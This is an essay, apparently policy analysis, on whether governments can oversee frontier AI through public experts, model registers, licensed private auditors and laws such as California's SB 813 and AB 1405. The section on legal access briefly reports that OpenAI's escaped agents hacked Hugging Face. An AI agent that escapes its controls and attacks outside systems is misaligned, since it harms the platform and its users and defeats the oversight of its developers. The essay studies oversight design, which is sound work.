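Courts would struggle to make developers pay for even 30 per cent of the damage. A case is easier to prove when a chatbot has encouraged somebody to self-harm, because there is a known victim and usually a record of the conversation. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack would first have to find out which model the criminal used, and then prove that the developer had been careless. A job applicant whom hiring software rejected unfairly may never suspect it. Court cases can also take years, and the developer may have sold several newer generations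 of models by the time it loses. Finally, a company cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but a start-up that caused a disaster could go bankrupt.

An insurer can spread some of these losses, and it has its own reason to pay for tests, because it needs to know how likely a claim is before it sets a premium. From 1866, for example, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured, thirty years after the Franklin Institute worked out boiler safety standards. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to estimate the odds, and an explosion in one town did not cause others elsewhere. AI insurers, by contrast, have few past claims to go on, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week, a risk insurers try to avoid.

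Insurers do sell cover where the law is unclear, usually by charging more or limiting what they will pay, so Hadfield and Freedman probably go too far when they argue that insurers cannot price AI risk at all until governments settle who is liable for what. Unclear law still makes premiums a poor guide to how safe a model is. It also makes tests of how a model will behave less useful to insurers, because they cannot predict what a court will decide.

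The preferred solution in an article published by Fathom is to give developers a legal reward for testing. Under a bill in Ohio, a developer that submits its AI systems to checks by a state-licensed private body, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), would gain a *rebuttable presumption* that it took reasonable care. A court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Insurers could then offer lower premiums to developers that pass, and large customers, including governments, could refuse to buy from those that do not. Fathom, which is headed by Andrew Freedman, argues for IVOs.

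The Ohio approach would create demand for testing without forcing developers to buy it, though the state would still have to license the IVOs and decide what they must check. But the presumption makes a lawsuit harder to win, which lowers the expected damages that gave developers a reason to test. If one IVO is more lenient than another and both confer the same protection, developers have an incentive to choose the lenient one. Whether they buy a good test then depends on how strictly the state supervises the IVOs.

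## Whether governments can close the gap by hiring experts

A state that licenses private bodies to check AI systems needs officials who can tell a good test from a bad one. If it can recruit such people, it could also ask them to build the tests, and there would be less reason to create a market in oversight. Hadfield and Clark argue that recruitment would not be enough. Their case has three parts, any of which could be wrong while the others are right:

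- Governments cannot match what AI companies pay.
- Engineers on the public payroll would lack the capital, computing power, freedom to fail and rewards that invention requires.
- Most knowledge about frontier models stays inside the companies, so public experts would have too little to work with.

### Pay, posts and departures

A government without experts tends to leave the work of regulation to the companies. Clark and Hadfield cite European law, which gave people the right to make search engines remove irrelevant or obsolete results about them, but left the search engines to judge the requests. In 2016, Google estimated that its internal panels were deciding close to 600 requests a day. Clark and Hadfield blame such delegation on governments' limited money and technical skill.

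Britain's AI Security Institute pays its engineers outside the government's usual framework for digital staff. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advertisement from July 2026, gives the full scale:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
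| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base into a pension, which comes to about £21,600 a year at that level.

The top salary is worth about $195,000. Some of Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers in San Francisco offered $315,000 to $560,000, excluding any shares in the company. The gap is large even allowing for San Francisco's high cost of living, and it is far larger for the most sought-after researchers. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

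Matching the advertised salaries by paying 100 people $560,000 each, or about £417,000, would cost roughly £27 million a year more than employing them all at the institute's top rate. In October 2026, the British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover the difference for more than four years. The obstacle is probably political, since each of these officials would earn more than twice as much as the Prime Minister. Shares are harder to match than salaries because a public body has none to give.

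The AI Security Institute has recruited well without matching either. In June 2026, it had more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

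The leadership then changed quickly. Leung became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By 12 October, the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* invited expressions of interest in the post of research director. On 23 November, the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed Irving as a former chief scientist. A body of this size depends heavily on a few senior people, though these changes don't show that pay drove anyone away.

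The vacancies do not suggest a severe shortage. The institute listed eight openings on 12 October, at least four of which were general invitations to express interest, and had no technical posts open on 23 November. However, an employer may stop advertising a post because it has given up on filling it. Security vetting also reduces the number of eligible candidates. The institute can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, but the post advertised in July normally required five years' residence in the UK.

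The United States has hired prominent researchers too. Hadfield and Clark mention Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. But Congress gave the institute no more than $10 million in the 2024 budget. Its first director left in February 2025, and early that year its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, dismissed dozens of recently hired staff. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most federal white-collar salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, almost the same as the British institute's top rate.

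American recruitment has also been inconsistent. In March 2025, the government closed 18F, an in-house team of about 90 technologists that built software for federal agencies. That December it announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. These salaries would attract many good programmers, but the closure of 18F may deter people from leaving secure jobs to join. Staff on two-year terms will also leave soon after they have learned the work.

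The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists as well as engineers. When it recruited its first technology specialists in 2024, it offered contract posts with basic pay starting at roughly €4,000 a month. Allowances and low taxes add to the value of EU salaries, but the pay is still well below the British starting salary and even further below Anthropic's.

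Governments pay much less than frontier developers, but the British case shows that they can still hire capable people. Some researchers will accept a lower salary to influence policy, publish their work or see several companies' models before release. It is less clear whether governments can keep these researchers for long or find enough for every agency that needs them.

### Whether public engineers can invent

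Hadfield and Clark write that "governments are not designed to take the risks, financial and otherwise" that new technology requires. They want venture capitalists to invest in several methods of oversight, expecting some to fail.

Suppose a new way of testing models costs £5 million to try and has a one-in-ten chance of working. An investor who backs ten such projects has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one success may pay for all the failures. An agency that can afford only one project has a 90 per cent chance of failing and then having to explain the loss to auditors. If the project succeeds, the engineer who ran it may get a promotion, whereas a founder would own part of a valuable company.

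This is a good account of why small agencies are cautious. But a government can also back ten projects, and its engineers may care about things other than money.

The AI Security Institute is the best counterexample, because it has built the kind of tools that Hadfield and Clark doubt public employees would invent. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which METR and other evaluators have since adopted. It also built the cyber ranges that showed how quickly models' hacking skills were improving. In its job advertisements, the institute promises ample computing power and freedom to pursue risky research "without product pressure". Its output gives some support to that claim, though employers tend to describe themselves favorably.

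Its hardest range took five months to build, and new models soon beat it. But METR, a private non-profit, took almost ten months to produce results on its harder tasks. Good tests seem to be slow to build in both the public and private sectors. A company with venture capital might build them faster, but we can't tell from these two cases.

The institute is also an unusual public body. It reports having direct lines to the Prime Minister's office, and it concentrates on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas Hadfield and Clark are concerned with every field that AI disrupts, including medical devices, banking and hiring. If 40 regulators each needed ten experts at the institute's top rate, salaries and pensions would cost about £67 million a year. A large country could afford that but might struggle to find 400 suitable people. The institute's success is good evidence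 that one well-supported public laboratory can invent useful tests, but weaker evidence that governments could do the same across the economy.

### Prizes and public competitions

A government can organise invention without employing the inventors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, hires programme managers for a few years at a time and pays outside teams to do most of the work.

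In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course fastest. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again the next year, when five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Hadfield and Clark think governments lack this tolerance of failure. DARPA could tolerate a public failure because a prize costs little when nobody wins, and because its job is to fund things that may not work.

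The race had a clear finish line, but there is no equally clear test of whether an AI system is "fair" or "safe". The race also helped to create a new technology, not a way to regulate it. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford University, went on to start Google's self-driving car project. When Clark and Hadfield wrote in 2019, the industry still had no effective regulatory regime that balanced the risks of such cars against their benefits.

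DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was closer to building a tool for oversight. Teams built AI systems that searched software for security flaws and repaired them. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, fixed 43 of them, and also discovered 18 real flaws. The winning team received $4 million. A public agency got private engineers to invent a protective technology quickly, using models from frontier developers. But the organisers could score the results because they knew where they had put the flaws. A competition for the best test of unfair hiring software would be harder to score, because the organisers would first have to settle what counts as unfair.

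NIST's competitions to choose encryption standards show how a public body can judge work it could not have produced alone. In 1997 NIST asked cryptographers for a new method of encrypting data. Fifteen teams from around the world entered, and NIST invited everyone, including the rival teams, to attack the designs. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgian researchers, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard the following year.

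NIST ran a similar process for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers submitted 82 designs by late 2017. Some serious candidates failed only in 2022, when one researcher broke a finalist called Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop and two others broke a design called SIKE in about an hour. The process worked, because outsiders exposed the weak designs before NIST had made them standards.

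AI oversight, like encryption, must withstand clever opponents, so a regulator could copy the practice of inviting attacks. But an encryption method is a short piece of published mathematics that anyone can examine, while the most capable AI models are trade secrets. The competitions are also slow. NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, more than seven and a half years after its call for designs. That pace is acceptable for a method meant to last decades, but too slow for a test that the next model may make obsolete.

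NIST's record also gives reason for caution about trusting a public body's judgement. In 2006 NIST recommended a random-number generator, Dual EC, which researchers soon suspected of containing a secret weakness planted by the National Security Agency. NIST withdrew the recommendation only after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion in 2013. Letting outsiders try to break a standard seems to matter at least as much as public ownership.

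The examples of DARPA and NIST support only part of Hadfield and Clark's argument. Private teams did most of the inventing, so a government probably should not rely only on its own employees. But neither agency needed licensed private regulators. Each defined a problem, paid for or invited solutions, and kept enough experts on staff to judge the results.

### Fees that pay for public staff

Drug regulation offers a way to raise money for those experts. In the early 1990s, American drug companies typically waited more than two years for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire staff, in return for meeting deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, as the US Government Accountability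 Office reported in 2002.

The money would be trivial for a frontier developer. In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than 40 minutes during the third quarter of 2026. One such fee would pay about 20 people for a year at the British institute's top rate, including pensions.

Drug companies agreed in 1992 to pay fees to the FDA in return for faster decisions, because they could not sell a drug until the agency approved it. Most AI developers can release a model without permission and would gain nothing from a quicker review. A legislature could still charge them, as governments already charge banks for the cost of supervising them, but it should expect more resistance than drug companies put up.

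An agency paid by an industry may also try to please it. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with drug companies every five years. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data, but a deadline puts pressure on a reviewer who still has doubts. Private regulators would face similar pressure, perhaps stronger, because the companies they regulate could switch to a competing regulator, while drug companies have no alternative to the FDA.

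The fees are strong evidence that industry money can expand a public agency's staff, but not that the added staff can invent new methods. The new reviewers could use established methods for clinical trials, whereas AI inspectors would have to invent many of theirs.

### Legal access and the skill to use it

Hiring experts gives a government technical skill but not legal power, and even excellent inspectors can do little if a company refuses to show them its models. Governments still need the skill, because an official with legal power but little expertise can demand every document about a model and still not know which test result is missing.

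Britain has technical skill but little power to compel developers, whose agreement its institute needs to test models before release. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack. On 30 November the Prime Minister still only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The European Commission, by contrast, can compel companies to let it evaluate general-purpose models, but its AI Office has had to build up its technical staff on lower pay.

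Onwurah's letter also raised a problem with experts moving between government and industry. Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds cutting-edge research. Hiring from industry brings knowledge into government, but an official who hopes to join a developer may be reluctant to anger it.

AI companies do not always know the most about a risk. The US government, for example, knows far more about nuclear weapons than any AI developer does. President Biden's 2023 order told the energy secretary to develop tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to build a tool for spotting dangerous nuclear questions, which was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. For such risks, private regulators would need access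 to the government's secrets as well as the companies'.

Hadfield's own proposal for access does not depend on a private market. In July 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, Hadfield called for a national register of large AI models. It would work like this:

1. A developer that wants to deploy a frontier model in a country registers it with the government. The original threshold was just above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available.
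2. The developer discloses the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the amount and sources of its training data, the tests it has run, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. It does not have to pass any test.
3. The government keeps this information confidential and can penalise false or incomplete answers. Expert staff compare disclosures from all the developers.
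4. Commercial buyers must check that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country.
5. If a serious danger appears, the government suspends the registration, and buyers have to stop using the model.

Hadfield compares registering AI models with the existing registers of cars, medical devices and pesticides. If buyers check that a model is registered, foreign developers have a reason to register, and the government doesn't have to watch every sale. Registration could also build expertise in government, because officials could see results from many developers, while no single company sees all its rivals' results. If one developer reported that its model had a dangerous ability, officials could ask the others whether they had looked for it.

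Hadfield has proposed a separate register for AI agents that buy, sell and sign contracts. Each agent would have a lasting identity linked to a person or company that others could sue, or perhaps eventually to the agent's own assets. The register would help regulators as well as courts, because harm done by agents that nobody can trace is hard to count.

A model register would solve only part of the problem. Developers can report the results of tests they have run, but not of tests that nobody has invented, and they may not understand their own models. The original proposal also applies when a developer wants to deploy a model, but frontier developers use some models internally for months before release. The government might therefore learn about a model only after that model had helped to build the next one. Suspending a registration would not stop a criminal who had stolen a copy of the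 model, while a law-abiding hospital would have to stop using it immediately.

The first and last of these gaps would remain even if private regulators did the testing. The gap in timing is easier to close, since a law could require registration when training begins or when staff first use the model. Biden's order came close to this by requiring developers to notify the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

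Secrecy is therefore a strong argument for compulsory access but a weak one for private oversight, because a private regulator has no automatic right to see a developer's files either. Hadfield and Clark would give it access through a contract that the law requires the developer to sign, but the law could also give a public inspector access to the same files. Private regulators might still use that access better if they attracted more skilled people, but that argument depends on pay and the conditions for invention rather than on secrecy.

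### Judging the private overseers

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that under their proposal, a government would still need enough technical experts to license private regulators and check their work. The difficulty of hiring them "might be mitigated" but would remain. Hadfield and Clark expect the job to be smaller because the government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of, for example, 1,000 AI companies.

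Suppose an expert needs two weeks a year to inspect one company and twenty to inspect one private regulator. Overseeing 1,000 companies directly would take 2,000 weeks of work a year, or about 43 full-time experts. Overseeing ten private regulators instead would take 200 weeks, or between four and five experts. This would save a lot of work in overseeing hiring software, which many companies make. It would save little or none for frontier models, because a handful of developers might have nearly as many regulators.

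Even if a government needed fewer inspectors, they would need just as much skill. Hadfield and Clark describe how a government might license firms that red-team models to see whether they could help people make biological weapons. A public expert group would decide whether a firm's methods justified "high confidence" that a model was not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attacks, and would keep revising what those terms meant. Its members would have to understand red-teaming about as well as the firms they licensed, so a government without the expertise to test AI could easily lack the expertise to license those firms.

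The precedents that Hadfield and Clark themselves cite are discouraging, because handing over the technical work did not make governments any better at noticing when it was done badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies judged the safety of investments with no formal government oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation regulator relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work, and government inspectors repeatedly warned that oversight was inadequate.

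Hadfield replies that a government can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them. A passenger can tell that a train is late without knowing how to run a railway. Similarly, officials could compare accident rates among self-driving cars overseen by different private regulators, and take away a regulator's licence if the cars it oversaw crashed too often.

This works when the harm is fairly common, somebody notices it, officials can trace it to the right company, and the results arrive before the technology has changed. Self-driving cars meet these conditions reasonably well. Even rare events like deaths can be measured with enough driving. Human drivers in America have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer. Comparing minor crashes would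 take much less time. Hiring software fits less well, because rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected, but an auditor can collect the decisions and compare them.

Officials can learn little from a few years without a catastrophe about how well a private regulator prevents them. In a hypothetical case, two private regulators each oversee five frontier developers. Each developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under the good regulator, and a 1 per cent chance under the bad one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 97.5 per cent under the good regulator and 78 per cent under the bad one. If officials start out thinking a regulator is equally likely to be good or bad, five clean years should raise their confidence that it is good from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent. They would need about 65 clean years to reach 95 per cent.

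So the reply fails for biological weapons, the example that Hadfield and Clark work out in most detail. Their licensing standard there is "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable. That is a forecast rather than an outcome, and the expert group would have to judge it by examining the firm's methods. The existing arrangement that Hadfield compares with a regulatory market works in a similar way. FINRA, a private body, regulates American stockbrokers, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules, and Hadfield notes that this supervision is not based on outcomes.

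Officials could make up for the lack of catastrophes by creating artificial failures, which would show within weeks how well a private regulator detects problems. Actual catastrophes might not show this in decades. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might test a private regulator of drones by trying to break into the systems it oversees. For frontier AI, officials could give a red-teaming firm models with hidden dangerous abilities and count how many the firm found, as DARPA did with planted software flaws. If officials planted 20 such abilities and required the firm to find at least 17, a firm that usually finds 90 per cent would pass about 87 per cent of the time, and one that usually finds 60 per cent would pass less than 2 per cent of the time.

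The hidden abilities would have to resemble real ones, or firms would become good at finding only the planted kind. Designing realistic ones would take people who know how models acquire dangerous abilities and how red teams miss them, and frontier developers want to hire the same people.

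## Requiring companies to buy oversight from licensed private bodies

Hadfield and Clark call their remedy a *regulatory market*. A government sets the result it wants and licenses several private organisations, which may be businesses or non-profits, to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these organisations as its regulator. The regulators compete for customers, and the government audits their results and can take away their licences.

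If companies had to hire licensed private regulators, investors in oversight tools would have paying customers. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How the market would work

A private regulator would have more power than an auditor. Companies would sign contracts accepting its rules, and the government would authorise it to impose requirements and collect fines. For example, it might require banks to use differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data so that nobody can work out facts about a single customer. Or it might let each bank propose a technique, which the regulator would then test. Every bank would need a licensed regulator, but it could switch to a different one.

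Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public. Suppose a government allows self-driving cars at most one serious accident per million miles. One regulator meets the limit by requiring expensive sensors. Another analyses driving data, finds that most accidents happen at junctions, and meets the same limit by making the cars slow down there. Car makers will prefer the cheaper method, so the first regulator has to improve. But if the government could not count accidents reliably, car makers would have just as much reason to hire a regulator that charged little because it did nothing to prevent accidents.

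To preserve competition among regulators, Clark and Hadfield suggested capping each one's market share and making it easy for companies to switch. A regulator that lost a client would have to hand over the client's test sets and results so that the next regulator could build on them. These would have to go directly to the new regulator, because a company that saw the test questions could train its model on them.

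Hadfield and Clark work through the example of testing whether frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government announces when it expects to license red-teaming firms. It also sets a date by which every frontier developer, including those that publish their models' weights, must have a paid contract with one.
2. A public expert group adopts a general standard, that a firm's testing must justify "high confidence" that a model would not give this kind of help. It offers early guidance to firms that plan to apply.
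3. Firms submit their methods, and the group decides which of them to license.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed firm, pays its fee and submits its models for testing.
5. The group re-examines the licensed firms, often at first, and makes the standard more specific as it learns. A firm that falls short can lose its licence.

They chose red-teaming because AI companies already pay for it. They expect today's non-profit evaluators either to raise more philanthropic money or to become businesses and seek investors. The expert group would still need public-sector experts, who are scarce, even though a market is supposed to reduce the need for them.

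A private regulator could also work in several countries at once. In another of their examples, seven regulators check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Regulators 1 to 3 audit the training data, regulators 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the results, and regulator 7 convenes jury-like panels. Canada licenses all seven. Japan does not trust the panels and licenses only 1 to 6, while the United Arab Emirates does not trust checks on training data and licenses only 4 to 7. A company that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, but one that hires regulator 1 can sell only in Canada and Japan.

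An advantage of this arrangement is that countries don't have to agree on what is fair. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Australia, Europe and Japan tried to harmonise their rules for medical devices from 1992 until 2011, without success. A worldwide market would also give private regulators more customers, though not many more for frontier models, because the same few developers serve every country.

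### What the new laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 is the closer of the two to a regulatory market. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of approving independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must publish its criteria and application requirements by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no date for approving the first IVO.

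An applicant must show that it has expert staff and is independent of the companies it assesses, and it must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. It can charge "reasonable market rates", but no payment may depend on the result of an assessment. SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, so it offers IVOs an official endorsement but no guaranteed customers.

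AB 1405 regulates AI auditors whether or not they are IVOs. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. In SB 813, a "covered" audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

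Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The signed version has a more general ban on relationships that would reasonably impair an auditor's independence.

| Feature of the proposal | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Government sets a result for AI systems | No, only criteria for IVOs | No, only rules for auditors |
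| Companies must buy oversight | No | No such duty in the official summary |
| Government approves the overseers | Yes, if they apply | Registration, compulsory from 2029 |
| Overseers can make rules and impose fines | No | No such power in the official summary |
| Overseers lose approval if the systems they check do harm | Not a listed ground | Not a listed ground |

The most important gap in SB 813 is that the agency does not have to compare what happens to the systems that different IVOs approve. Its procedures for removing an IVO must consider dishonesty, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, weak cybersecurity and conduct that calls the IVO's competence into question. The last of these might cover an IVO that missed an obvious danger. But the annual reports that IVOs must file cover their methods, governance and funding, not how many systems failed or what harm followed. With only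 that information, the agency could not tell whether an IVO charged less because it was efficient or because it was lenient.

An earlier version of the bill would have done more to define what AI systems should achieve. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced safety standards that went well beyond it. The signed law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the group that campaigns for IVOs, as the source of the January 2026 version.

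Both laws start slowly compared with the pace of AI progress. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about twentyfold between the signing and the deadline for SB 813's criteria, and about two hundredfold by the time AB 1405's register opens.

Other states and cities have tried different parts of the design. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop. This guarantees auditors paying customers, which California does not. Ohio's bill instead rewards developers that get an IVO's approval by presuming that they took reasonable care. California gives much less protection, because under SB 813 an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Weaker protection will attract fewer developers, but it also leaves them more exposed in a lawsuit if their IVO was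 lenient.

Since July 2023, New York City has allowed employers to use hiring software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, but the law sets no pass mark. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. A legal duty to buy an audit therefore creates little demand if companies can easily decide that it does not apply to them.

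A federal bill that Clark's company, Anthropic, was circulating in Congress also omits licensing, the main safeguard in Clark's proposal. Without licensing, a government cannot punish a lax evaluator by revoking its licence. Politico published the bill in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

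### Choosing a lenient overseer

American credit ratings show what can happen when companies must buy a private judgement and can choose who makes it. A credit rating agency rates how likely a borrower is to repay. When John Moody began rating railway bonds in 1909, investors paid for the ratings and wanted them to be accurate. From the 1930s, financial regulators used the ratings to limit what banks could buy, and in 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) officially recognised a few agencies. In the same decade, the agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors. A borrower needed a rating to sell bonds, wanted a high one, and could go to another agency.

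The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

Clark and Hadfield argue that the credit rating agencies lacked government oversight. The SEC had shielded the agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. This is a fair defence of Clark and Hadfield's design, because nobody was auditing the agencies' results or threatening to withdraw their recognition.

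After the crisis, the SEC suspended some agencies, but it was harder on small ones. In 2013 it barred the small agency Egan-Jones from officially rating government and asset-backed securities for 18 months because of false statements in its application. In 2015 the much larger Standard & Poor's (S&P) agreed to stop rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year. S&P and Moody's still produce about four fifths of all official ratings, and so many financial rules rely on their ratings that the SEC could hardly shut either down. Clark and Hadfield cite the same problem as one of their reasons for limiting the market share of licensed private bodies.

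But a limit on market share could make a private regulator more dependent on each client. Suppose that a regulator has N clients, who all pay the same fee. If it is strict with one of them, it loses that client's fee. If it is lenient, it keeps the fee, but the government finds out with probability d and revokes its licence, which costs it all N fees. Being strict pays when

d × N > 1

To deter a regulator with ten clients from being lenient, the government needs to catch leniency more than 10 per cent of the time. With two clients, it needs to catch it more than half the time, and with one client, even certain detection only makes the regulator indifferent between leniency and strictness. If there are four frontier developers, a single regulator serving all of them could be fairly independent but would have no competitors. Four regulators with one client each would compete, but none could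 risk losing its only client. Fines, or licences covering several kinds of AI, would help by giving the regulator more to lose.

Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to watch each other, since each could win customers by exposing a rival that cheats. This would work best where outsiders can see the results, as with car crashes. A red-teaming firm usually cannot examine the models its rivals have tested, so it would struggle to prove that a rival had missed something.

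California's ban on payment by results deals with the crudest form of dependence, but a company can still hire someone else next year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe their test of a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

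This is strong evidence because chance decided which factories got the new system. However, inspectors can measure smoke again with the same instrument, while many AI tests have no agreed method to repeat. Assigning private regulators to companies at random would also stop companies from choosing their regulator, and that choice is supposed to make regulators compete. A government could keep some of the competition by assigning more clients to the regulators with the best results, if it could measure those results.

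An evaluator can depend on a developer for credits to use its models, as well as for its fee. METR reportedly used $400,000 worth of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, in one investigation, and OpenAI paid for the credits. The same amount would pay for almost 2,400 runs of Britain's hardest cyber test at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run. The credits made a larger investigation possible, and they are not evidence that METR was lenient with anyone. But a non-profit that needs a developer's credits for its next investigation could lose them by embarrassing the developer. A law could reduce this risk by requiring developers to give every licensed evaluator the same credits, whatever its findings.

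### When officials stop checking

Boeing's 737 MAX is a different sort of failure, because Boeing was largely checking itself. Before 2004, manufacturers paid the engineers who certified aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but those engineers reported directly to the agency. A new system then let manufacturers choose and manage the engineers, while the FAA made spot checks.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that Boeing had documented poorly pushed their noses down. Clark and Hadfield describe problems that government inspectors had found in the FAA's oversight well before the crashes. One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who did work on the agency's behalf, and in 2014 reviewed the work of nine of them. The government inspectors also confirmed complaints that FAA managers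 had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account.

Clark and Hadfield suggest that an independent start-up would have done better if its goal had been to ensure that new aircraft were safe and that ordinary pilots could learn to fly them within a day. Its staff would not have had to defy their managers to report a problem. This is plausible, since Boeing managers reportedly discouraged staff from raising concerns about the software. But if the start-up had depended on Boeing for most of its income, it would have faced similar pressure.

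The FAA responded by taking back the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and a 2020 law gave it more control over Boeing's certifying staff. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA then limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build and put more inspectors in its factories. This suggests that a government that delegates checks needs to keep enough inspectors to take the checks back.

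Hadfield and Clark accept that public oversight of private regulators would need robust funding, but argue that regulation would not depend entirely on government budgets because AI companies' fees would cover at least some of the cost. But the government would still pay for the public oversight, which is the part that failed at the FAA. Even a register of auditors costs money. California's agency estimated that running the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The signed law lets the agency charge auditors registration fees, so some of that budget would not depend on state funds.

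### Medical devices, lawyers and stockbrokers

Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about the Medical Device Single Audit Program. A manufacturer pays a private auditor to check how it manages quality, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the report. Officials from these countries supervise the auditors and sometimes watch them at work. The number of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when there were 14 auditing organisations. Clark and Hadfield added that a company would find it harder to capture five governments than one.

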